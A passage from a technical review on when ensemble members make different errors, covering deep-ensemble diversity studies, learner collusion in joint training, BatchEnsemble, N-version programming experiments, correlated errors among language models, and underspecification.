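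r = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p))

Adjusted for small differences in accuracy, the correlation between the models' errors (r) is about 0.76 for the base model and its restarted copy, and about 0.37 for the base model and ALIGN. If the errors were independent, exactly one model in a pair would be right on about 36% of images, so even the least correlated pair was far from independent.

The averages for the five categories rise in the order of the table, but the evidence for that order is uneven. The objective category has only two models, and both fall within the range for architecture. In the dataset category, one model used a larger set of labelled images with an ordinary objective, and it differed from the base model on only 12.5% of images. The other three changed both the data and the objective. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models with the least similar errors tend to change both, so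 the study cannot isolate the effect of either.

### Members that are better at different images

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely and then averaged the outputs, so when two models disagreed, the more confident one usually decided the ensemble's answer. Two models that fail on different images therefore gain most from being combined if each is more confident than the other on the images it gets right.

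The networks failed on different images more often as their training methods diverged. The base model and its restarted copy did not clearly differ in confidence. A model with a different architecture tended to be more confident than the base model on images that only the former classified correctly, but these images were not concentrated in particular classes.

The clearest division was between the base model and CLIP, another model trained on images and text from the web. CLIP did better on man-made objects, while the base model did better on nature. The researchers suspect that this is because the two datasets were collected differently. Giving each model more weight on its stronger classes corrected fewer than 15 more images than a plain average, so the plain average captured nearly all of the benefit.

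Averaging the two models' confidence scores sometimes gave the right answer when both models were wrong. It did so on 94 images with the restarted copy, 190 with a different architecture and 355 with CLIP. This can happen when both models rank the right class second and disagree about the first. Averaging can therefore correct a few inputs that every member gets wrong, which choosing among the members' final answers cannot do.

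Even a weak model can improve an ensemble if its training was different enough. Combining a base model that scored 76.2% with a version of CLIP that scored only 63.3% raised accuracy to 77.7%. In another test, the first model scored 82.9% and every model added to it scored below 78%, yet the best combination reached 86.7%.

### Diverse members or strong members

An ensemble can gain a lot from diversity and still be less accurate than a single better model. The original ALIGN reached 83.4% in combination with the base model, but ALIGN scored 84.7% alone after its final layer had been fitted to ImageNet's labels. Adding the much weaker base model to the strongest model in the study lowered its accuracy from 90.2% to 89.0%.

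Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, examined this choice with a pool of 304 trained networks. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for the CIFAR10 photographs and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar accuracy but different designs or training. For comparison, they built others from four separately trained copies of one design.

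Mixed ensembles did slightly better when the members were equally accurate. But the best ensembles contained the most accurate networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. The same was true on unfamiliar images. Among random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, the most diverse was the best.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept accuracy within a narrow range to find out which differences in training make networks fail on different inputs. Abe and colleagues instead let accuracy vary, and found that using better networks usually brought a larger gain than mixing designs. An engineer who has several equally accurate networks can still benefit from choosing dissimilar ones.

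### Training that rewards disagreement

Engineers can also try to create diversity directly by rewarding members for disagreeing during training. In negative correlation learning, a method from the 1990s, each member's loss includes a penalty for errors that correlate with the other members' errors. For squared error, this is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the members' spread around their average from the loss.

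Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, study a general version of this idea. They train all the members together to minimise

L = (members' mean loss) − β × (diversity)

where diversity is the members' mean loss minus the ensemble's loss. With β = 0, each member trains independently. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the ensemble's own loss, and the method is called joint training.

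Joint training did worse in practice than independent training, even though it minimises exactly the quantity the engineer cares about. Jeffares and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet with eight network designs, and independent training did better with every one, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five small ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

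A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members both predict 9. Their average is 9, and the ensemble's squared error is 1. Now add a number b to one prediction and subtract it from the other. The average is still 9, but the members' mean squared error rises to 1 + b² and their spread rises to b². The training loss becomes

L = 1 + b² − βb² = 1 + (1 − β)b²

The shift raises the loss by b² under independent training, so training removes it. Under joint training, the shift does not change the loss, so b can be arbitrarily large. If β is above 1, the loss falls without limit as the shift grows. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for a wide range of loss functions when β is above 1.

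The two members in this example appear diverse, but they still contain the same information and their average has the same error. The researchers call this effect "learner collusion". They tested for it on several numerical datasets, including weather measurements and the ages of shellfish, by raising β gradually from 0 to 1.

The spread grew sharply as β approached 1. On the weather data it rose from about 0.02 to around 2, while the ensemble's squared error stayed between about 0.11 and 0.13. Much of this diversity consisted of constant offsets, with some members always too high and others always too low. Removing the offsets left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically eliminated about half of the diversity.

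The members had also come to depend on each other. Removing some of them at random after training raised the error substantially for values of β near 1 and hardly at all for lower values. A jointly trained ensemble may therefore work badly after losing a member, which matters if engineers want it for redundancy.

Joint training also led to a larger gap between training loss and test loss on two datasets of small photographs. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that the artificial diversity does not carry over to new inputs. Because the problem appeared mainly near β = 1, they leave open whether a weaker reward could be useful.

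### Why enforced diversity harms large classifiers

Abe and colleagues also tested weaker rewards for disagreement and found that the result depends on network size. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets, using four measures of disagreement that they could either reward or penalise.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement had roughly the opposite effect, harming 56% of the ensembles of small networks, while 74% of those with large networks did as well as before or better.

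The harm also appeared on ImageNet, where three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.5% with ordinary training. A moderate reward for disagreement (equivalent to β = 0.5) lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one (equivalent to β = 0.9) to 70.2%.

Abe and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that large classifiers are usually right and confident. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. None can go much higher, so to disagree more, at least one has to go lower. If one drops to 0.58, the average falls to 0.88. Rewarding disagreement would be harmless if it affected only wrong predictions, but nobody knows during training which test predictions will be wrong.

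The reward increased disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. This was also true of small networks, but they make more wrong or uncertain predictions, and disagreement can improve those enough to make up for the damage to the others.

If this explanation is right, ensembles that predict unbounded numbers should not have this problem, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement did help large networks on such tasks. Jeffares and colleagues found failures in numerical prediction, but these are compatible with that result because they appeared mainly when the reward was close to its maximum.

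### Ensembles whose members barely differ

Some methods produce several nominal members with very little diversity. BatchEnsemble (Wen et al., 2020) is meant to provide the benefits of an ensemble while using little more memory than one network. All members share the same main weights, but each member also has two short lists of numbers for every layer, one with an entry for each row of the weight matrix and one with an entry for each column. Each member multiplies every shared weight by the entries for that weight's row and column.

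BatchEnsemble saves a lot of memory. In a layer with 512 rows and 512 columns, a separate member would need 262,144 weights, while a BatchEnsemble member adds only 1,024 numbers, one factor for each row and column. But the members can differ only in ways that these factors allow.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested how much the members differ in practice. They used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment five times. Their comparison included four separately trained networks and MC Dropout, which runs one network four times with different units randomly switched off. They measured disagreement by how much more uncertain the averaged prediction was than a typical member's prediction. This difference is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

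| Method | Weights, in millions | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Disagreement, ordinary images | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 11.2 | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| MC Dropout | 11.2 | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 11.2 | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Four separate networks | 44.7 | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |

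BatchEnsemble was no more accurate than one network, and its members disagreed about a twentieth as much as separately trained networks. On photographs of house numbers, which were not among the training classes, its disagreement was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the separate networks. This is a disadvantage if engineers want to use disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar.

Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical answers, even on distorted digits and pictures of clothing, and their weights were almost the same. In the photograph experiment, BatchEnsemble saved only a modest amount of training time, taking 61 minutes against 75 for four separate networks, because the team showed every member all of the data.

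These results are less favourable than those of Wen and colleagues, who used larger networks and trained them for several times as long. Zamyatin and colleagues think scale explains much of the difference, but they did not repeat the original experiments. Their results therefore don't rule out useful diversity in larger networks.

Training every member separately does not guarantee diversity either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links and can represent molecules or road systems, for example. They tested ensembles of five networks with different initial weights on eight datasets and repeated the main experiments ten times.

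The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 71.1% on a dataset of scientific papers, and from 97.0% to 97.2% on a dataset of molecules. In three classification tasks, the ensembles increased the probability assigned to the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images. In tasks with numerical answers, the increase was typically about 5%. Ensembles of ten networks gave almost the same results.

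In estimating traffic speeds on a road network, the typical error was 13.5 for a single neural network and 13.6 for the ensemble. The ensemble was also far too confident. On a score that rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty, it did worse than a simple rule that gave the same average and range for every point on the map.

Vieira and colleagues found that the separately trained networks made very similar predictions. They link this to how each layer updates a point by combining its values with those of its neighbours, which tends to smooth out differences across the graph. They also derived a limit on how far members can disagree, which depends on how the graph's points are linked and how much the outputs vary between neighbours.

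If this explanation is right, members should differ more when linked points tend to have different values. The results are partly consistent with this. The largest gain came on a dataset of that kind, where the ensemble reduced the typical error from 1.22 to 1.13, although the improvement varied considerably between runs.

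## When do the members fail together?

Software engineers faced coincident failures before neural-network researchers did. The case for N-version programming depended on separately written versions failing independently. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and do so independently, they would fail together once in a million runs.

By the mid-1980s, engineers relied on pairs of programs in real systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways compared two signalling programs and switched the lights to red when they disagreed. Neither arrangement protects against both programs making the same mistake.

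### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

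Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

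About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programs tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. They checked for an angle of zero but not for 180 degrees, which also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment. When they asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

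Voting would still have helped a great deal. The average program failed on 702 of the million cases. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that in an average group of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37 cases, or one nineteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one.

The experiment started a dispute, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing their work. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports one objection, that students are not professional developers. However, the student with the most experience of real-time systems also wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralise their result, since they had tested a single application with programs of about 300 to 1,000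 lines.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains these coincident failures mathematically, on the basis that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. It is close to 0 for an easy input and higher for one that many programmers handle wrongly. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Now average over all the inputs that the programs meet in use, and write E for this average. One program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

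E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on a given input, two members that failed independently would both fail with probability (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose two programs each have a 0.1 chance of failing on the same tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so if their failures were independent overall, their joint failure rate would be 0.0001. Even if they fail independently on any given input, the actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high.

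The error correlation between the two programs is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. Here it is 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09. When failures are rare, a correlation that looks negligible can therefore mean ten times as many joint failures as there would be if the programs failed independently.

How much a vote suffers depends on how hard the hardest inputs are. In each column of this table, a single program fails on 1% of inputs:

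| | All inputs equally hard | A tenth of inputs have a failure chance of 0.1 | One input in a hundred defeats every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs fail together | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Majority of 3 fails | 0.03% | 0.28% | 1% |
| Majority of 15 fails | practically never | 0.0003% | 1% |

In the middle column, the programs fail together far more often than independence predicts, yet a large vote is almost always right. On every input, most programs succeed, and a large enough group will reflect that. In the last column, voting achieves nothing. As more programs of the same kind join the vote, it ends up failing on exactly those inputs where θ is above one half. (This assumes that programs that fail give the same wrong answer, as they must when only two answers are possible.)

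The same calculation applies to an ensemble if θ(x) is the chance that a network fails on x after a fresh training run. Fortuna and Bertalanič use it for repeated answers from one language model. They point out that the correlation between these answers measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and that it can arise without interaction between the agents. The correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across 13 models and five sets of questions.

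Some inputs are hard because of the structure of the task. Bishop describes an example from programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One output was on if any of several conditions held, so a mistake in calculating one condition was visible only when all the others were off. Suppose the others are all off on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and two programs make mistakes in the remaining condition independently, with probabilities a and b. They visibly fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together with probability abP₀. However rare the mistakes are, this is 1/P₀ times the probability of failing together if the visible failures were independent.

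The missile task contained many steps of this kind, and Bishop suspects that it was close to a worst case. But programs for tasks with little scope for such masking also failed together. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors, a group of three failed only about four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with better programs, the average improvement was about 13-fold.

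### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all programs as random draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), a program from each fails together with the other with probability

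E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar conclusion for a related model of redundant hardware. If each method in the earlier example has a failure chance of 0.1 on a different tenth of inputs, each program still fails 1% of the time, but the two never fail together.

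Members that differ only in their random start all come from the same training process, so the chance that two of them fail together, averaged over possible runs, is never lower than it would be if they failed independently. This limits what engineers can gain from such members. Using a different sensor or kind of training data can change which inputs are hard, as it did for the diesel-engine networks.

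Bishop reports a real case of negative correlation in the reactor programs. A fault in one program could only turn a 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a 1 into a 0. Whenever one of these faults produced a wrong output, the other program's output was right.

Using different methods cannot help when the problem lies in the specification that all the teams share. In a German reactor experiment, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the teams' individual mistakes but few of the misunderstandings they shared. Networks have no written specification, but wrong labels or missing cases in the training data can have a similar effect, because every member may be trained on the same data.

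### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment again with producing many programs from one specification, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. If they use several models to write the programs, the benefit depends partly on how often different models make the same mistakes.

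In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
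| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. Even after allowing for these shared features, more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

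Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong option on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong. Accurate models mostly miss difficult questions, which may have the most tempting wrong options.

Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since good models would then agree on an answer that the key counts as wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found signs of such an effect when they asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Removing the questions whose official answers looked implausible lowered the average correlation between the models' errors from 0.63 to 0.41. Even then, every model erred in the same direction on 19% of the questions.

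Accurate models agree whenever they are both right, so Kim and colleagues look only at shared mistakes. They compare this approach with *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and others, 2025), which adjusts for accuracy and also uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options. By that measure, two models can count as similar if they give substantial probability to the same options, even when their final answers differ. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and others also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

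Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used individual models as judges and counted an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the judge.

Supporters of N-version programming had hoped to save work in a similar way, by running two versions on many cases and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed. In a repeat of the reactor experiment, such comparisons revealed 31 of 33 faults. But a comparison cannot reveal an error when all the versions give the same wrong output.

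### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how well voting works among recent models from different companies in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them, and a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

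Manrique and colleagues found that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They conclude that voting does not help, because the models share misconceptions. Their figure covers all the models that failed on a question, while Kim and colleagues' figures cover pairs, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

Their conclusion is fair if the vote is compared with the best model, but the vote did much better than a typical model. The 15 models were right on 74.6% of the questions on average, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who had to pick a model without knowing which was best would usually have done better with the vote.

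The figure of 98.4% is also weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because if 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The number of models that were right on each question is more informative. All 15 were right on 95 questions, and no more than three were right on 27.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair. Two of the ten hardest were about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another concerned a court ruling from 2024 that probably came too late for their training data. One contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions can make every member fail at once, as a faulty specification can, and adding other models would not fix the problem.

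### How far a growing ensemble can improve

More members reduce the vote's error only up to a point. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated where this point lies for yes-or-no questions. They give each member j a hidden score for each question,

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

where U is a random number that all members share and ξ_j is a random number of the member's own. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A low value of U stands for a hard question. The member is wrong if its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen so that its accuracy is α. The correlation between any two scores is ρ, which is not the same as the error correlation r and is usually larger.

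In a very large ensemble, the members' own random numbers cancel out. More than half of the members are then wrong when √ρ U is below τ. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, then τ is Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and the vote's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

For members that are right 80% of the time, the limits are:

| Correlation between scores, ρ | Error rate of an unlimited number of members |
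|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the answers can do better. The limit is the share of questions that more than half of the members get wrong, which is the same condition as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Turkmen and colleagues tested twelve language models on medical questions and found an average score correlation of 0.55 between pairs. The equation above gives every pair the same correlation, but the measured correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. With a separate correlation for each pair, the statistical model closely reproduced how often different numbers of members failed together.

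If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would always consist of the most accurate models. Correlated errors can make another group better, so Turkmen and colleagues build the group one model at a time. At each step, they add the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the group's answers already provide. They estimate this from questions with known answers.

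On the medical questions, the best group chosen this way had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%, so even careful selection lowered the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. In one run, the selected group contained two OpenAI models and one from each of three other companies, all at least 72.9% accurate. A rule that penalised similar answers more strongly added a model with only 66% accuracy at the second step, and the error rate of its groups levelled off at around 17.3%.

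Larger groups did worse. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six selected models to about 17.1% with all 13. Turkmen and colleagues attribute this mostly to their combination rule, which has to learn how to interpret every possible pattern of answers. With 13 models there are 8,192 patterns, many of which rarely occur.

### When wrong answers scatter

Even if members are often wrong on the same questions, their vote can still be correct, provided that their wrong answers differ.

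Suppose a question has five options and each member has a 40% chance of choosing the right one. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, 15% of the members choose each wrong option, so in a large group the right answer gets the most votes even though most members are wrong. If 45% of the members instead choose the same wrong option, that option wins, although the members' accuracy is still 40%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič turn this into a general rule for repeated answers from one model. As the number of answers grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. They used the rule to predict the accuracy of votes among up to 30 answers, with an average error of only 0.48 percentage points.

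Most of the models tested had to give an answer before explaining it, and voting over 30 answers instead of using one changed their accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Two models reasoned before answering regardless of the instructions, and voting raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. In a test with one model, making the output more random lowered the correlation between answers and made it more likely that at least one was right, but the vote did not improve because the additional variety consisted of wrong answers.

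Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the difference in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. A chain of reasoning can go wrong in many ways, so failed attempts tend to arrive at different answers, while successful attempts arrive at the same one. A model that lacks a fact, however, may give the same wrong answer every time. They cite a 2023 experiment in which voting over several lines of reasoning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points.

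Arbuzov and colleagues base this on other people's results and ran no experiments of their own. The Colombian results are consistent with it, since the questions depended mostly on legal knowledge and the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

Voting also works better when the members are about equally good. An ordinary vote gives each member the same weight, so several weak models can outvote a strong one. This helps explain why Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on questions with a definite answer. The best team of five was right on 83.2% of them, compared with 86.8% for its strongest model. On numerical estimates, where opposite errors can cancel out, a team of five small models did beat its best member, with an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude compared with 1.80.

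An engineer with a labelled test set can check whether the most common answer is usually right. For new inputs, Arbuzov and colleagues admit that they cannot tell in advance whether the members will make different errors or the same one. When members disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but they may also all agree on the same wrong answer.

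## Do networks with the same test score compute the same function?

Two networks with the same test score can fail on different test inputs. Even two that give the same answer to every test input can differ on inputs outside the test set. Sharkey and Sharkey thought this rarely happens when networks have learnt the same data, because a set of data seems to lead to "usually only one function".

### The case for a single function

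In 1990 Kolen and Pollack argued that backpropagation is sensitive to its initial weights. The Sharkeys replied that this sensitivity affects the course of training but not usually the function a successful network learns. They expected the same of networks with different numbers of hidden units.

The 1995 experiments with Neary and the diesel-engine results both fit this view, but they show agreement only on test sets for small tasks. This doesn't establish that the networks agree on every possible input, because many functions can match both the training and the test examples and still differ elsewhere. Suppose two networks disagree on 0.2% of the inputs that an engine produces. A random test set of 314 examples would contain none of those inputs about 53% of the time. It also wouldn't show whether the networks agree on inputs of a different kind, such as readings from another engine.

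### Comparing the predictions of separately trained networks

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks with different initial weights learn different functions. Comparing the weights cannot settle this. If an engineer swaps two hidden units together with their connections, the list of weights changes and the function stays the same. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions. Their measure of disagreement is

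d = (number of inputs to which the two networks assign different classes) / (number of inputs)

Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so they also divided d by the error rate.

They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and further networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They compared these with versions of a single network, some saved at different points in its training and others made by slightly changing its final weights. The versions of a single network made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

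Fort and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. They measured how much the predicted probabilities differed within a group of networks, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. The difference was 0.384 for separately trained networks and 0.153 for versions from a single training run.

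D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines all the random choices in training. The networks' accuracies were all close to 75.9%, but a pair of them typically disagreed on 16.0% of the test images.

If two networks have accuracy a and their predictions are otherwise unrelated, Fort and colleagues show that with C classes they should disagree on a fraction

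2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² × (C − 2)/(C − 1)

of inputs. For an accuracy of 75.9% and 1,000 classes, this is about 42%. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed much less than that, so the shared data and design had fixed a large part of the function, but clearly not all of it.

A random seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, each changed the predictions, and the initial weights had the larger effect. On graphics processors, even runs with the same initial weights and order did not produce exactly the same predictions.

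They also examined the networks that lie between two trained ones. The loss rises steeply along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, but it stays low along some curved paths. Accuracy remains fairly constant on such a path while the predictions change, so networks of similar quality can compute many different functions. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still attributes the success of ensembles to networks with different seeds settling in separate low-loss regions.

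The diesel-engine networks made few errors, so they could disagree on only a few inputs. On harder tasks, the claim that data leads to a single function is wrong. The Sharkeys' advice to vary the training data holds up better, and it fits the results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

### Two rules with the same score

Disagreements on a test set are at least visible. A more serious problem arises when two features always occur together in the available data.

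Suppose that in every training and test example, late fuel injection makes an engine's pressure peak both late and low, while healthy engines have a peak with normal timing and height. A network could learn to report a fault either when the peak is late or when it is low.

| Pressure peak | Occurs in the test set | "Late" rule | "Low" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and low | yes | fault | fault |
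| On time and normal | yes | no fault | no fault |
| On time and low | no | no fault | fault |
| Late and normal | no | fault | no fault |

Both rules are right on 100% of the test set, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. But if the pressure sensor drifts and starts to read low, the "low" rule reports a fault on every healthy cycle, while the "late" rule still works.

A vote does not solve this problem. If three of five members have learnt the "low" rule, the vote follows that rule on every input. Suppose that each training run independently has a 70% chance of producing the "low" rule, which is the wrong one. Then a vote of five follows the wrong rule with probability 84%, and a vote of fifteen with probability 95%. If each run instead had a 70% chance of producing the "late" rule, adding members would raise the chance of following the right rule by the same amount.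 Voting makes the more likely rule even more likely to be followed, and the test score does not show which rule that is.

A mixed ensemble provides a warning, because its members disagree when the two features stop occurring together. But in about 17% of five-member ensembles, all the members would have learnt the same rule, nearly always the wrong one, and would agree on the wrong answers. A test set would expose the difference if it included even one example with a low peak at the normal time.

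### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models with similar test performance. The test then gives engineers no reason to prefer one of these models, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one they get.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day and infections lasting 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do a transmission rate of 0.7 per day and infections lasting 2 days. The two versions fit the early data almost equally well. But as immunity spreads, the first predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected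 at once, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

To find out whether neural networks have the same problem, they tested their 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs altered in various ways and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The copies shared this first stage and differed only in how the team then adapted them to ImageNet.

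| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, average accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.5 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

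If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The effect was much smaller for images with altered brightness and for ObjectNet. But two ResNet-50 networks typically disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, so average accuracy hides some of the difference between networks.

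D'Amour and colleagues found no clear relationship between a network's ordinary score and its score under any of these changes to the images, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not have helped much. The larger BiT networks were more accurate on all the tests, but their scores still varied.

The team found similar variation in medical systems. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients differed only in their initial weights for the final training stage. Their scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was too large to be easily explained by the smaller number of images from that camera. The probabilities given by two of the networks were similarly reliable for every familiar camera but differed in reliability for the new one.

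Another group of networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, to test how much the networks relied on hospital routine. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one network were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

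D'Amour and colleagues also analysed random-feature models mathematically. Two models with different random weights can have the same error on ordinary data. However, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one model's weights, roughly triples that model's error and hardly affects the other's. This favours ensembles, because their members have different weak points, but it also means that an engineer can't infer one member's weak points from another's.

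### One hundred versions of BERT

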